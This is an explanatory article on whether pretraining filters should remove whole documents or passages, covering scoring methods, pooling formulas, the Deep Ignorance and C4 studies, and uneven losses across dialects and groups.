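# Filtering Pretraining Data by Document or by Passage: The Problem of Mixed-Content Documents

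## What mixed-content documents are and why filters work on whole documents

Pretraining data filtering is the removal of unwanted text from the data on which a developer first trains a language model. Developers filter to remove spam, duplicates and pornography, to protect personal data and, in recent years, to keep models from learning things like how to make a biological weapon. Most filters keep or drop a whole document at a time, usually a web page. This works when a document is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, but many are mixed-content documents, which contain both harmful and harmless passages. Filtering these as a whole will often do some damage, either by keeping harmful text or by discarding harmless text.

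### From the training loss to a filter's decision

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. The quantity that the algorithm pushes down is the loss:

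$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A confident, correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum, while a token assigned a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9.

Documents do not appear in this formula. Reflection pretrained Beam, an open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens packed into sequences of 16,384 tokens each (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Within a sequence, each token counts equally in the average, whether it comes from a sentence about nerve gas or one about sourdough. Mathematically, a developer could withhold a paragraph or a single word just as well as a whole document.

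A filter has a scorer, a threshold and a rule for what happens to text on the wrong side of the threshold. The scorer can be very crude. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most pretraining as relying on simple rules, such as lists of blocked web addresses and checks for explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content. Other developers train a classifier, a model (often a small one) that learns from labelled examples to give each text a score, for instance between 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on how such tools could serve censors, keywords and blocked domains are suited to removing specific facts or events, while a classifier can pick out more abstract concepts and viewpoints but requires more technical work.

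The threshold is the score above which the filter removes text. Lowering it makes the filter miss less harmful text but remove more harmless text. Precision is the share of removed text that was harmful, and recall is the share of harmful text that the filter removed. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, 20 of them harmful. With a high threshold, the filter removes 30 documents, 15 of them harmful, so precision is 50% and recall is 75%. If the developer lowers the threshold and the filter removes 60 documents, 19 of them harmful, recall rises to 95% but precision falls to about 32%.

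Both figures depend on what one counts. For mixed documents, a filter can look excellent when one counts documents and poor when one counts the tokens inside them.

### Two examples

A 5,000-token article on the history of industrial chemistry might cover dye makers, patent disputes, a factory fire and wartime contracts. It might also include one 150-token paragraph, 3% of the article, with enough working detail about a toxic agent that a weapons specialist would want it kept from a model. If a filter drops the article, the removal is counted as correct, with nothing harmless lost, when measured by document, even though 97% of the removed tokens were harmless. If the filter keeps the article, the model trains on the harmful paragraph too.

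The other example is a 2,000-token essay in which a historian reprints 400 tokens of a propaganda leaflet, then exposes its invented statistics and doctored quotation and identifies the ministry that paid for the printing. A school might assign the essay even though the leaflet is vile.

The two cases differ in how much the surrounding text matters. The dangerous paragraph in the chemistry article would be just as dangerous on its own, because the text about dye makers doesn't change what it teaches. In the essay, however, the historian quotes the leaflet to refute it, and removing the leaflet would leave the refutation without the claims it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this dependence on context among the reasons why filtering large datasets is hard, along with cost, filtering errors and the many languages of the web.

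### Why the document became the unit

Filters work on whole documents largely because text reaches a developer in documents and every early step of a data pipeline handles it in that form. Reflection, for example, started with 245 billion raw web pages. It extracted the text of each page, computed a short fingerprint from that text and removed pages whose fingerprints matched, which left 97 billion documents. It then gave every document a set of quality scores and used three lightweight classifiers to sort the documents into mathematics, code and science, with the remainder split by language. It applied separate rules to each group, and for most of the English-language text, a classifier's quality score then determined what was kept. By the time a developer checks for harmful content, each document already has an entry in a table, so adding a column for harmfulness is easy.

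Labels also usually apply to whole documents. To train its classifier for English web text, Reflection used a strong language model to judge whether each of several hundred thousand documents, drawn from a sample of 522 million, was worth keeping. Judging every sentence takes a person or a model much more work than judging the document once. It also requires deciding where the bad part begins and ends, which people will dispute even when they agree that the document has a bad part.

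Giving each document a single score also takes little compute. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the multi-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used less than 1% of the compute later used to train the model, but that it dropped many benign documents.

These are reasons of convenience and don't concern what a model learns. They are good reasons at a scale of 97 billion documents, but a developer with a motive can work around them, as Reflection did to remove broken text. A good part of its data came from PDF files, which software converted to text page by page, sometimes repeating the same line over and over. Reflection built a detector for such pages, with a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, and removed the bad pages individually, along with blank pages and bare reference lists. It then joined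 the remaining pages in order. It discarded the whole document only when more than 10% of the pages contained repetition. Commercial pretraining therefore already uses a filter that removes parts of documents and falls back to removing whole ones, although broken text is much easier to recognise than dangerous text.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish far less about filtering harmful text. Reflection devotes one paragraph of its long report to safety filtering. The company removed material that is "not safe for work", scrubbed sensitive personal information and plans "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for future models. The paragraph gives no threshold, precision, recall or amount removed, although the same report gives all these figures for filters that catch garbled or low-quality text. Reflection writes that its filters "detect, remove, or redact" content,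 which suggests that some of them cut passages and kept the rest of the document. Scrubbing personal details also suggests this, since nobody would want to lose a whole page over a telephone number. Reflection does not state whether the filter for sexual content cut passages or dropped whole pages.

In the training data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes filtering in a single sentence, stating that the data went through its processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". In the corresponding passage for the older GPT-5.6, OpenAI also mentioned safety classifiers that help keep out "harmful or sensitive content".

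European law has led to slightly more disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template that includes a field on the removal of illegal content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in this field that the company's measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" for Claude Opus 5. Neither company says whether it filters whole documents or passages, but the template requires only a "general description of measures taken". The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives both summaries a D+ for usefulness in its *GPAI Training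 Transparency* ratings, though these grades cover the whole form, not just filtering.

Developers were reticent about their filters even before these models. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and grouped their methods for keeping out harmful text into eight kinds, from word lists to toxicity classifiers to bare references to an in-house safety policy. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any such method. They also found that, after a period in which several teams published their filters and the results, newer reports returned to generic descriptions. Casper and colleagues try to explain why filtering worked in some studies and failed in another, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Precise comparison is difficult because model cards often omit how much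 data the developer removed and how much compute the filter used.

Some large laboratories may filter more finely than by document without saying so. Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who heads the research group EleutherAI, as saying "who knows if they do it". Published research mostly deals with filtering whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) observe in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Evidence about which unit to filter by therefore has to come from experiments, most of them on models much smaller than the ones people use.

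### What a filter is for

Developers filter harmful text with at least three different aims, and a result for one aim may not hold for the others.

One aim of filtering is to remove knowledge, so that the model cannot explain how to culture a pathogen, however cleverly someone asks. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities.

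A different aim of filtering is to reduce harmful output, such as slurs, threats and abuse. Developers with this aim care more about how the model writes than about what it knows. They use toxicity classifiers and lists of forbidden words.

The last is to shape dispositions, meaning how a model tends to act and what it treats as acceptable, such as whether it deceives or stays within the limits of its task. This is the newest of the three and the least clearly described in public. OpenAI partly credits changes in "the composition of our pre-training data" for the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, but does not describe the changes.

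Filtering has worked better for some of these aims than for others. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favourable when a developer filters out an entire field of science or engineering, which can make it hard to train the model in that field later. They find no such lasting effect for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

Which of the two example documents is a problem depends on the filter's aim. For someone removing dangerous knowledge, it is the chemistry article. The propaganda essay hardly matters, because a leaflet full of invented statistics teaches no dangerous skill. A toxicity filter would probably pass the chemistry article, since its hazardous paragraph is politely worded, and flag the essay. A developer concerned with dispositions might want more essays like the historian's in the training data, leaflet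 included, as examples of someone rebutting a lie.

Whether a filter should act on documents, passages or single tokens has to be considered separately for each aim, along with when that choice changes what the model can do or what it does. A finer filter is almost by definition more exact if its labels are right, but the resulting model may be no different. The hazardous paragraph may repeat what a hundred other pages contain, or its 150 tokens among trillions may teach the model nothing it could ever use. In either case, the only benefit of the finer filter is that it keeps the 4,850 harmless tokens around the paragraph. For knowledge, at least, Rathi and Radford tested the choice directly and found that filtering by token weakened the model on the unwanted subject as much as filtering by document did, with less damage to neighbouring subjects.

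## How a filter gives one score to a whole document

A document filter has to reduce the whole text to one number before it can apply a threshold. The same mixed-content document can score 0.07 by one method and 0.97 by another.

### Counting words

The simplest way to score a document is to check it against a blocklist, a list of forbidden words, and remove it if it contains any of them. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, used this rule. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that their list, which includes "sex", was originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The rule therefore removes a clinic's page about safe sex as well as a pornographic page. *Fietje* (2024) describes a small Dutch model whose makers applied the same rule with a list that includes "zak", which can be an insult but ordinarily means "bag".

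A rule like this is harsher on longer documents. Suppose one in 10,000 words of ordinary prose is on the list. A 500-word page then has about a 5% chance of containing a listed word, while a 50,000-word book of the same quality has a chance of over 99%.

One repair is to allow a certain number of matches. The dataset in *WebCode2M* (2024), a collection of web pages for training models to write page code, excludes a page only if it has more than 20 occurrences of listed words. Its makers reasoned that ordinary pages may contain a few such words and adult sites contain many. But a fixed allowance is still stricter on long texts than on short ones. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, divided the number of profane words by the number of all words instead. They were building ELMOD, a German and English model small enough to run on a phone, and wanted to keep documents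 that contain only isolated profane terms. Their threshold was 0.005, or one word in 200, so a 2,000-word interview can contain ten swear words and stay in. In the web snapshot for which they give counts, 99.09% of the documents that reached this step passed it. (A list of blocked addresses, which covered adult sites among others, had come first.)

The ratio is worth using because it takes only one division per document and keeps a stray listed word from removing a long text. In a document of under 200 words, however, a single listed word still exceeds the threshold. The ratio also misses concentrated abuse in long documents. A 5,000-word article with 20 slurs in one vicious paragraph has a ratio of 0.004 and passes, just as it would if the slurs were scattered throughout. Gold and colleagues report how many documents passed, but not whether the rule changed the model. The general quality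 filter in *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a similar proportion, but counts sentences instead of words. It drops a document if at least 20% of its sentences are questionable, so a 50-sentence page with nine questionable sentences passes.

### Classifiers that read the text

A developer who trains a classifier instead of using a word list must first decide how much text it can take as input at once. BERT, a 2018 language model that many small classifiers are built on, takes at most 512 tokens. If a developer gives such a classifier only the opening of each document, the score for the 5,000-token article on industrial chemistry depends only on its first tenth. The hazardous paragraph is in the second half, so it has no effect on the score, and no choice of threshold can correct for that.

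A classifier with a longer window can read the whole document, but one paragraph may still have little effect on the score. During training, the classifier learns the features that best separate harmful examples from the others. If nearly all the examples are either harmful throughout or harmless throughout, it can do well by relying on general subject and style. Style does affect such scores. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates the educational value of web pages. Rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the classifier's decision for about 7% of them.

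Some developers give each document several scores. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) rates every document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops it if any score falls below its threshold. This step cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Each document still gets only one safety score for its whole text.

### Combining passage scores

A developer can also cut the document into passages, score each one separately and then combine the scores. If the $n$ passages have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the usual ways to combine them are:

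$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_i s_i \qquad \text{noisy-OR} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - s_i)$$

The noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that the passage is harmful and calculates the probability that at least one passage is, assuming the passages are independent. The word rules are special cases in which every word scores 0 or 1. A blocklist where any match counts takes the maximum of these scores, and ELMOD's ratio is their mean.

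Suppose a document has 20 passages. One is plainly harmful and scores 0.95, and the other 19 score 0.02 each. The mean is (0.95 + 19 × 0.02) / 20, or about 0.07. The harmless text around a harmful passage lowers the document's score, which is called score dilution. The table compares this document with three others built from the same two kinds of passage.

| Document | Mean | Maximum | Noisy-OR |
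|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passages, one harmful | 0.067 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 20 passages, all harmless | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 200 passages, one harmful | 0.025 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 200 passages, all harmless | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If the filter uses the mean, a developer could catch the short mixed document by lowering the threshold to 0.05. The long one would still pass, and its score of 0.025 is so close to a harmless text's 0.020 that ordinary variation in a real classifier's scores would hide the difference.

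The noisy-OR makes the opposite error. A harmless document of 200 passages scores 0.98, which is higher than the short document with a really harmful passage, so any threshold that removes the short document also removes the harmless one. The classifier's score of 0.02 only marked a passage as harmless, but the formula treats it as a real 2% risk and compounds it over 200 passages. A classifier that gave harmless passages 0.001 would do better, but the long document would still score 0.18.

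Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found this problem in speech recognition. They trained systems to locate speech sounds in recordings, using labels that listed which sounds occurred but not when. The system that used the maximum had an error rate of about 41%, and the one that used the noisy-OR about 92%. In one recording of 130 time steps, the noisy-OR system gave one sound a probability of around 0.02 at every step, which the formula combined into 0.93 for the whole recording. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the failure to the assumption of independence, since neighbouring steps in a recording resemble each other, and conclude that the formula suits only small sets. The same objection applies to text. The passages of a long chemistry article share a vocabulary, so a classifier that scores chemical terms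 slightly too high will raise all 200 scores together.

The maximum scores all four documents correctly. It shares the blocklist's weakness, because one passage wrongly scored as harmful is enough to flag a document, and a longer document gives more chances for a mistake. It can also make training unstable because all the credit goes to the one top-scoring item, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out in the context of scoring the steps in a model's reasoning. A system can instead learn how much weight to give each passage, but then nothing ensures that one bad passage is enough to flag the document, so a harmful passage may again count for too little.

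### What a keep-or-drop decision costs

The maximum also shows where the harmful passage is, but a document filter doesn't use this information and drops the whole document. To see what this loses, take 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Twenty are harmful throughout, 80 contain 50 harmful tokens each, and 900 are clean. Of the million tokens, 24,000 are harmful, with 20,000 in the wholly harmful documents and 4,000 in the mixed ones.

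| Rule | Tokens removed | Harmless tokens removed | Harmful tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every affected document | 100,000 | 76,000 | 0 |
| Drop only the wholly harmful documents | 20,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Remove spans, with 90% precision and 90% recall | 24,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The first two rows assume a scorer that makes no mistakes, so the 76,000 harmless tokens lost in one case and the 4,000 harmful tokens left in the other are due entirely to the choice of unit. The first rule's precision is 100% by document but 24% by token.

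The span filter does well here despite its mistakes, but 90% precision is hard to reach. Harmless tokens outnumber harmful ones by about 40 to 1, so the filter can wrongly flag only one harmless token in 400. It also matters which documents contain the harmful tokens it misses. If the filter catches everything in the wholly harmful documents, all 2,400 missed tokens are in the mixed documents, and more than half of the harmful text in those documents remains.

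The table also doesn't show which rule is best. The first rule removes less than 8% of the harmless text and leaves no harmful text behind, so a developer who has text to spare and is filtering for something very dangerous may well prefer it.

Mixed documents are far more common for some subjects than in this example. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical content, found that only about 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens, according to their own classifier, and that 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, though about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical. At least 19% of all documents were therefore more than a tenth medical and would still have passed the document filter. Medicine is an unusually broad subject because people mention illness in all kinds of writing, so the share of mixed documents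 would be much smaller for a subject such as nerve agents.

### *Deep Ignorance*: a document filter in practice

The main evidence that dropping whole documents can work well is *Deep Ignorance* (2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and wanted them to be ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. It tested this safely with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

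The first of the filter's two stages was a blocklist. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted topics and then checked each term again, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with two or more of them went on to the second stage, as did 8.42% of the 410 million documents for the main part of pretraining. The rest stayed in after only a text search. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. More than a third of the documents in that set were on the unwanted topics, a far higher share than on the web.

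The second stage was a classifier based on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that reads up to 8,192 tokens at once. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. It read longer documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk passed the threshold, which is the maximum rule. The pretraining documents averaged about 1,200 tokens, so at most 15% of them could have been long enough for this rule to matter. The classifier gave each of the other documents a single score, so a harmful paragraph could still be diluted by the text around it.

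The threshold probably did more to catch mixed documents. The team set it at 0.0105, so a document failed if the classifier gave it little more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Even a badly diluted score can exceed that. The training labels also erred toward flagging documents. Llama labeled about 75,000 of the web pages that the blocklist had caught, with instructions to flag a document if it matched any single item on a list of concerns, and to flag borderline cases.

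The filter produced many false positives. The classifier removed, for example, a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, because the classifier scored only about one in nine of the documents caught by the blocklist as more likely harmful than not.

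The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more science in them. For one model, the team used what it called the strong filter, which removed every document that the blocklist caught in either phase. For another, it used the weak filter, which did the same in the first phase but in the second phase removed only the documents that the classifier also flagged, 4.96% of the total instead of 9.36%.

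Both filters removed much of the unwanted knowledge. The researchers dropped the test questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, the strongly filtered one 35.4% and the weakly filtered one 34.0%. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, while the filtered ones scored 24.4% and 26.8%, about the same as guessing. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The average score on four general benchmarks was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

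The team also retrained its models on 305 million tokens of papers about the unwanted topics, over 10,000 steps, to see how fast the knowledge came back. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one, according to the researchers' summary of *Deep Ignorance*. By comparison, circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up, failed after a small amount of the same retraining, and even after retraining on harmless Wikipedia text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression by repeatedly adjusting a model to predict medical text worse while pretraining it on filtered text. At one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

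Filtering, whether by document or by passage, would not stop a model from using the removed facts when they appear in its prompt. When the team put a paper's abstract in the prompt and asked about its contents, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

*Deep Ignorance* is a strong argument for filtering whole documents. With the strong filter, the team in effect chose the first row of the table above. They dropped about one document in twelve, many of them harmless, and the model's general ability fell by half a percentage point. The researchers concluded that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much. Their classifier also didn't have to locate the dangerous passages within a document.

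Some of this success depended on the setting. The team had plenty of other text and trained every model on the same number of tokens. For the weak filter, it replaced the documents dropped in the second phase with ones that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, which maintained the share of scientific text. Most of the documents removed in that phase were scientific papers, and a virology paper is likely to be about virology throughout, so mixed documents may have been a small part of the problem. The four benchmarks are too broad to reveal the loss of a narrow harmless subject. The comparison didn't include a model trained on documents with only the harmful passages cut out. The team released a model filtered at the threshold of 0.5, which kept far more harmless text, but left it out of the main tests. The results therefore don't show how much of the overfiltering was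 necessary, even for a filter that drops whole documents.

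## What is lost when a mostly harmless document is dropped

When a filter drops a mixed document, it also removes the harmless text from the training data. The effect on the model can be too small to notice. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter dropped about one document in twelve, and the model's general ability barely changed. But an average over broad tests can hide worse performance on a single subject, or on text by and about one group of people. Some of the harmful text may also be useful, because a model that has never seen abuse may be worse at recognising it.

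### Harmless text and the knowledge in it

Chen and colleagues filtered out weapons information, which removed about a third of what a model had learned about weapons, and found no significant loss in its other abilities. They tried six ways of scoring documents. The one that took the least compute looked for names from a list of dangerous items. The ones that took the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, in one case with written rules on what counts as harmful. The team had no labelled documents to test these scorers on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it that doesn't refuse requests wrote harmful ones by answering questions related to weapons.

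The team calculated each scorer's F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules reached 0.96, and a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. The team used the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all the pretraining data would have cost too much. These F1 scores are little evidence of how the scorers handle mixed documents, because they come from short answers to single exam questions, which are usually harmful or harmless throughout. The scores also didn't predict the results on real data very well. When the team added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on what the small model had flagged, filtering no longer reduced the trained model's knowledge of weapons and slightly increased it.

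Filtering with the small model alone, at a threshold of 0.939, lowered accuracy on the weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. The team found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions did not drop significantly either, though it fell more than in other subjects when the team filtered more aggressively.

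However, the experiment could hardly have detected the harm from losing text. Chen and colleagues built the filtered set from a larger pool so that it would have as many documents as the unfiltered set, which meant that other text replaced whatever the filter removed. The result suggests that a developer with spare text can replace the flagged documents without noticeable harm, but it doesn't show how much harm dropping them would do if there were no other text to replace them.

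In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep biology out of a small, 254-million-parameter model trained on a fixed collection, the English Wikipedia. Their weak filter dropped only articles that a classifier had labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also dropped all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because many of them contain some biology. Each article had only one label, so the filters could remove the biology in an article only by dropping the whole article.

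Because all the models trained for the same number of steps, the two filtered models spent more of their training on culture, geography and history, and both predicted articles on those subjects better than the unfiltered model did. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the weakly filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one, and the strictly filtered model did worse still. Some of this damage would have occurred even with perfect labels, because training on biology helps a model predict articles about medicine. The strict filter did additional damage by dropping whole neighbouring subjects.

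Glarou and Jaggi found a similar pattern in a model with a billion parameters. Their document filter ranked web pages by how medical they were and dropped the highest-ranked ones until 20% of all tokens were gone. This removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it dropped weren't medical. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data.

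The filtered model lost a fifth of its data but trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and it was slightly better at predicting the kind of general text that passes the filter. That measure missed the damage to its knowledge of particular subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi measured the model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, they found that filtering raised it by 0.03 for general subjects, 0.44 for biology and 1.27 for medicine. An increase of 0.44 means that the filtered model gave a typical token of the right answer about 36% less probability than the unfiltered model did. Dropping harmless documents doesn't explain all of the increase in biology, since a token filter in the same study raised the biology loss by even more, while also removing more medical knowledge.

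### Uneven losses across subjects and groups

The best-known case of uneven loss is C4, whose makers dropped every page that contained a word on their blocklist. Jesse Dodge and colleagues, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection with and without this step. C4 had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with the blocklist, and would have had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without it. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The dropped pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, as one would expect, since a longer page is more likely to contain at least one listed word.

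Classifiers also tend to remove long documents. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues report that documents in C4 that a classifier rated highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as average. In the Pile, another large collection, they were 3.5 times as long. This may be partly because books often contain strong language and erotic scenes.

Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100,000 dropped documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics. Among identity words, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. The team read 50 of the dropped documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be neither offensive nor sexual.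 Some of these were about same-sex marriage.

The blocklist also removed documents in some dialects of English at much higher rates than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model built from tweets and US census data. By this estimate, the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. One reason is that a blocklist matches words regardless of who uses them. Dodge and colleagues cite a slur that people find less offensive when Black speakers use it.

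The blocklist accounts for only a small part of the gap between dialects in C4. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the finished dataset and, judging from the removal rate, only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. Most of the scarcity therefore came from the web itself, from the method of identifying dialects or from earlier filters. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on data filtered this way to do poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't test this by training models with and without the blocklist.

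Filters other than word lists have this problem too. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 collections of pretraining text and found that African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the documents. Most of the automated filters they tested, whether for language, toxicity or quality, were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. They also found that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce and may reinforce harmful stereotypes, so keeping more of this text would cause other problems.

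Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same web pages. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl. They found an average of 128,000 mentions of named people per sample and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database. They divided the people into Western and "post-colonial", a group that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter would remove.

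| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
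| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

For every word list and toxicity classifier, a group of women lost the most. This is partly because "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. The two quality filters in the last rows removed more mentions of men, but they removed little harmful text. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged.

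The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. A developer who chooses one of these tools is therefore also choosing which harmless text to lose, probably without knowing it.

For the word lists and toxicity classifiers, Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only the mentions in flagged sentences. A filter that dropped a whole document for one flagged sentence would also remove every other mention in it, so document filtering would lose at least as many mentions as they counted, and probably many more. The losses could be more even across the four groups or less even, depending on who else appears in those documents.

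### The ability to recognise harm

A toxicity filter is supposed to make a model less abusive, but it also removes examples that could teach the model what abuse is. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al.) found that models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. They also did worse on most kinds of unrelated questions, perhaps partly because they had less training data.

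Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic training data might help make a model less toxic in the end. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which raised the total training text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice. Keeping the amount of C4 text fixed meant that any harm from adding 4chan text couldn't be due to a loss of clean text.

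The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was to tell the model in the prompt to be respectful. The team also tried steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. They looked for parts of the network where a simple classifier could tell toxic text from harmless text, and shifted the activity of 30 such parts in the harmless direction. They also tried preference training, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

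The table compares the model trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 10% of it. Toxicity is the average score, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts from Toxigen, a test with content about 13 demographic groups. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much each method damaged the model's general ability, and lower is better.

| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
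|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any such method, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. With every method, the 4chan model became the less toxic of the two. The weak steering result is the best argument for including the toxic data, because toxicity fell by two thirds with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model considerably, so comparing the two strong steering results directly is a bit unfair. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave about the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on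 Toxigen but slightly more toxic on a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scored 14.3 against 13.3.

Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen more abuse represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing much else. In support of this, simple classifiers using the model's internal activity were about one percentage point better at recognising toxic text when the model had trained on 25% 4chan text. But when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the clean model.

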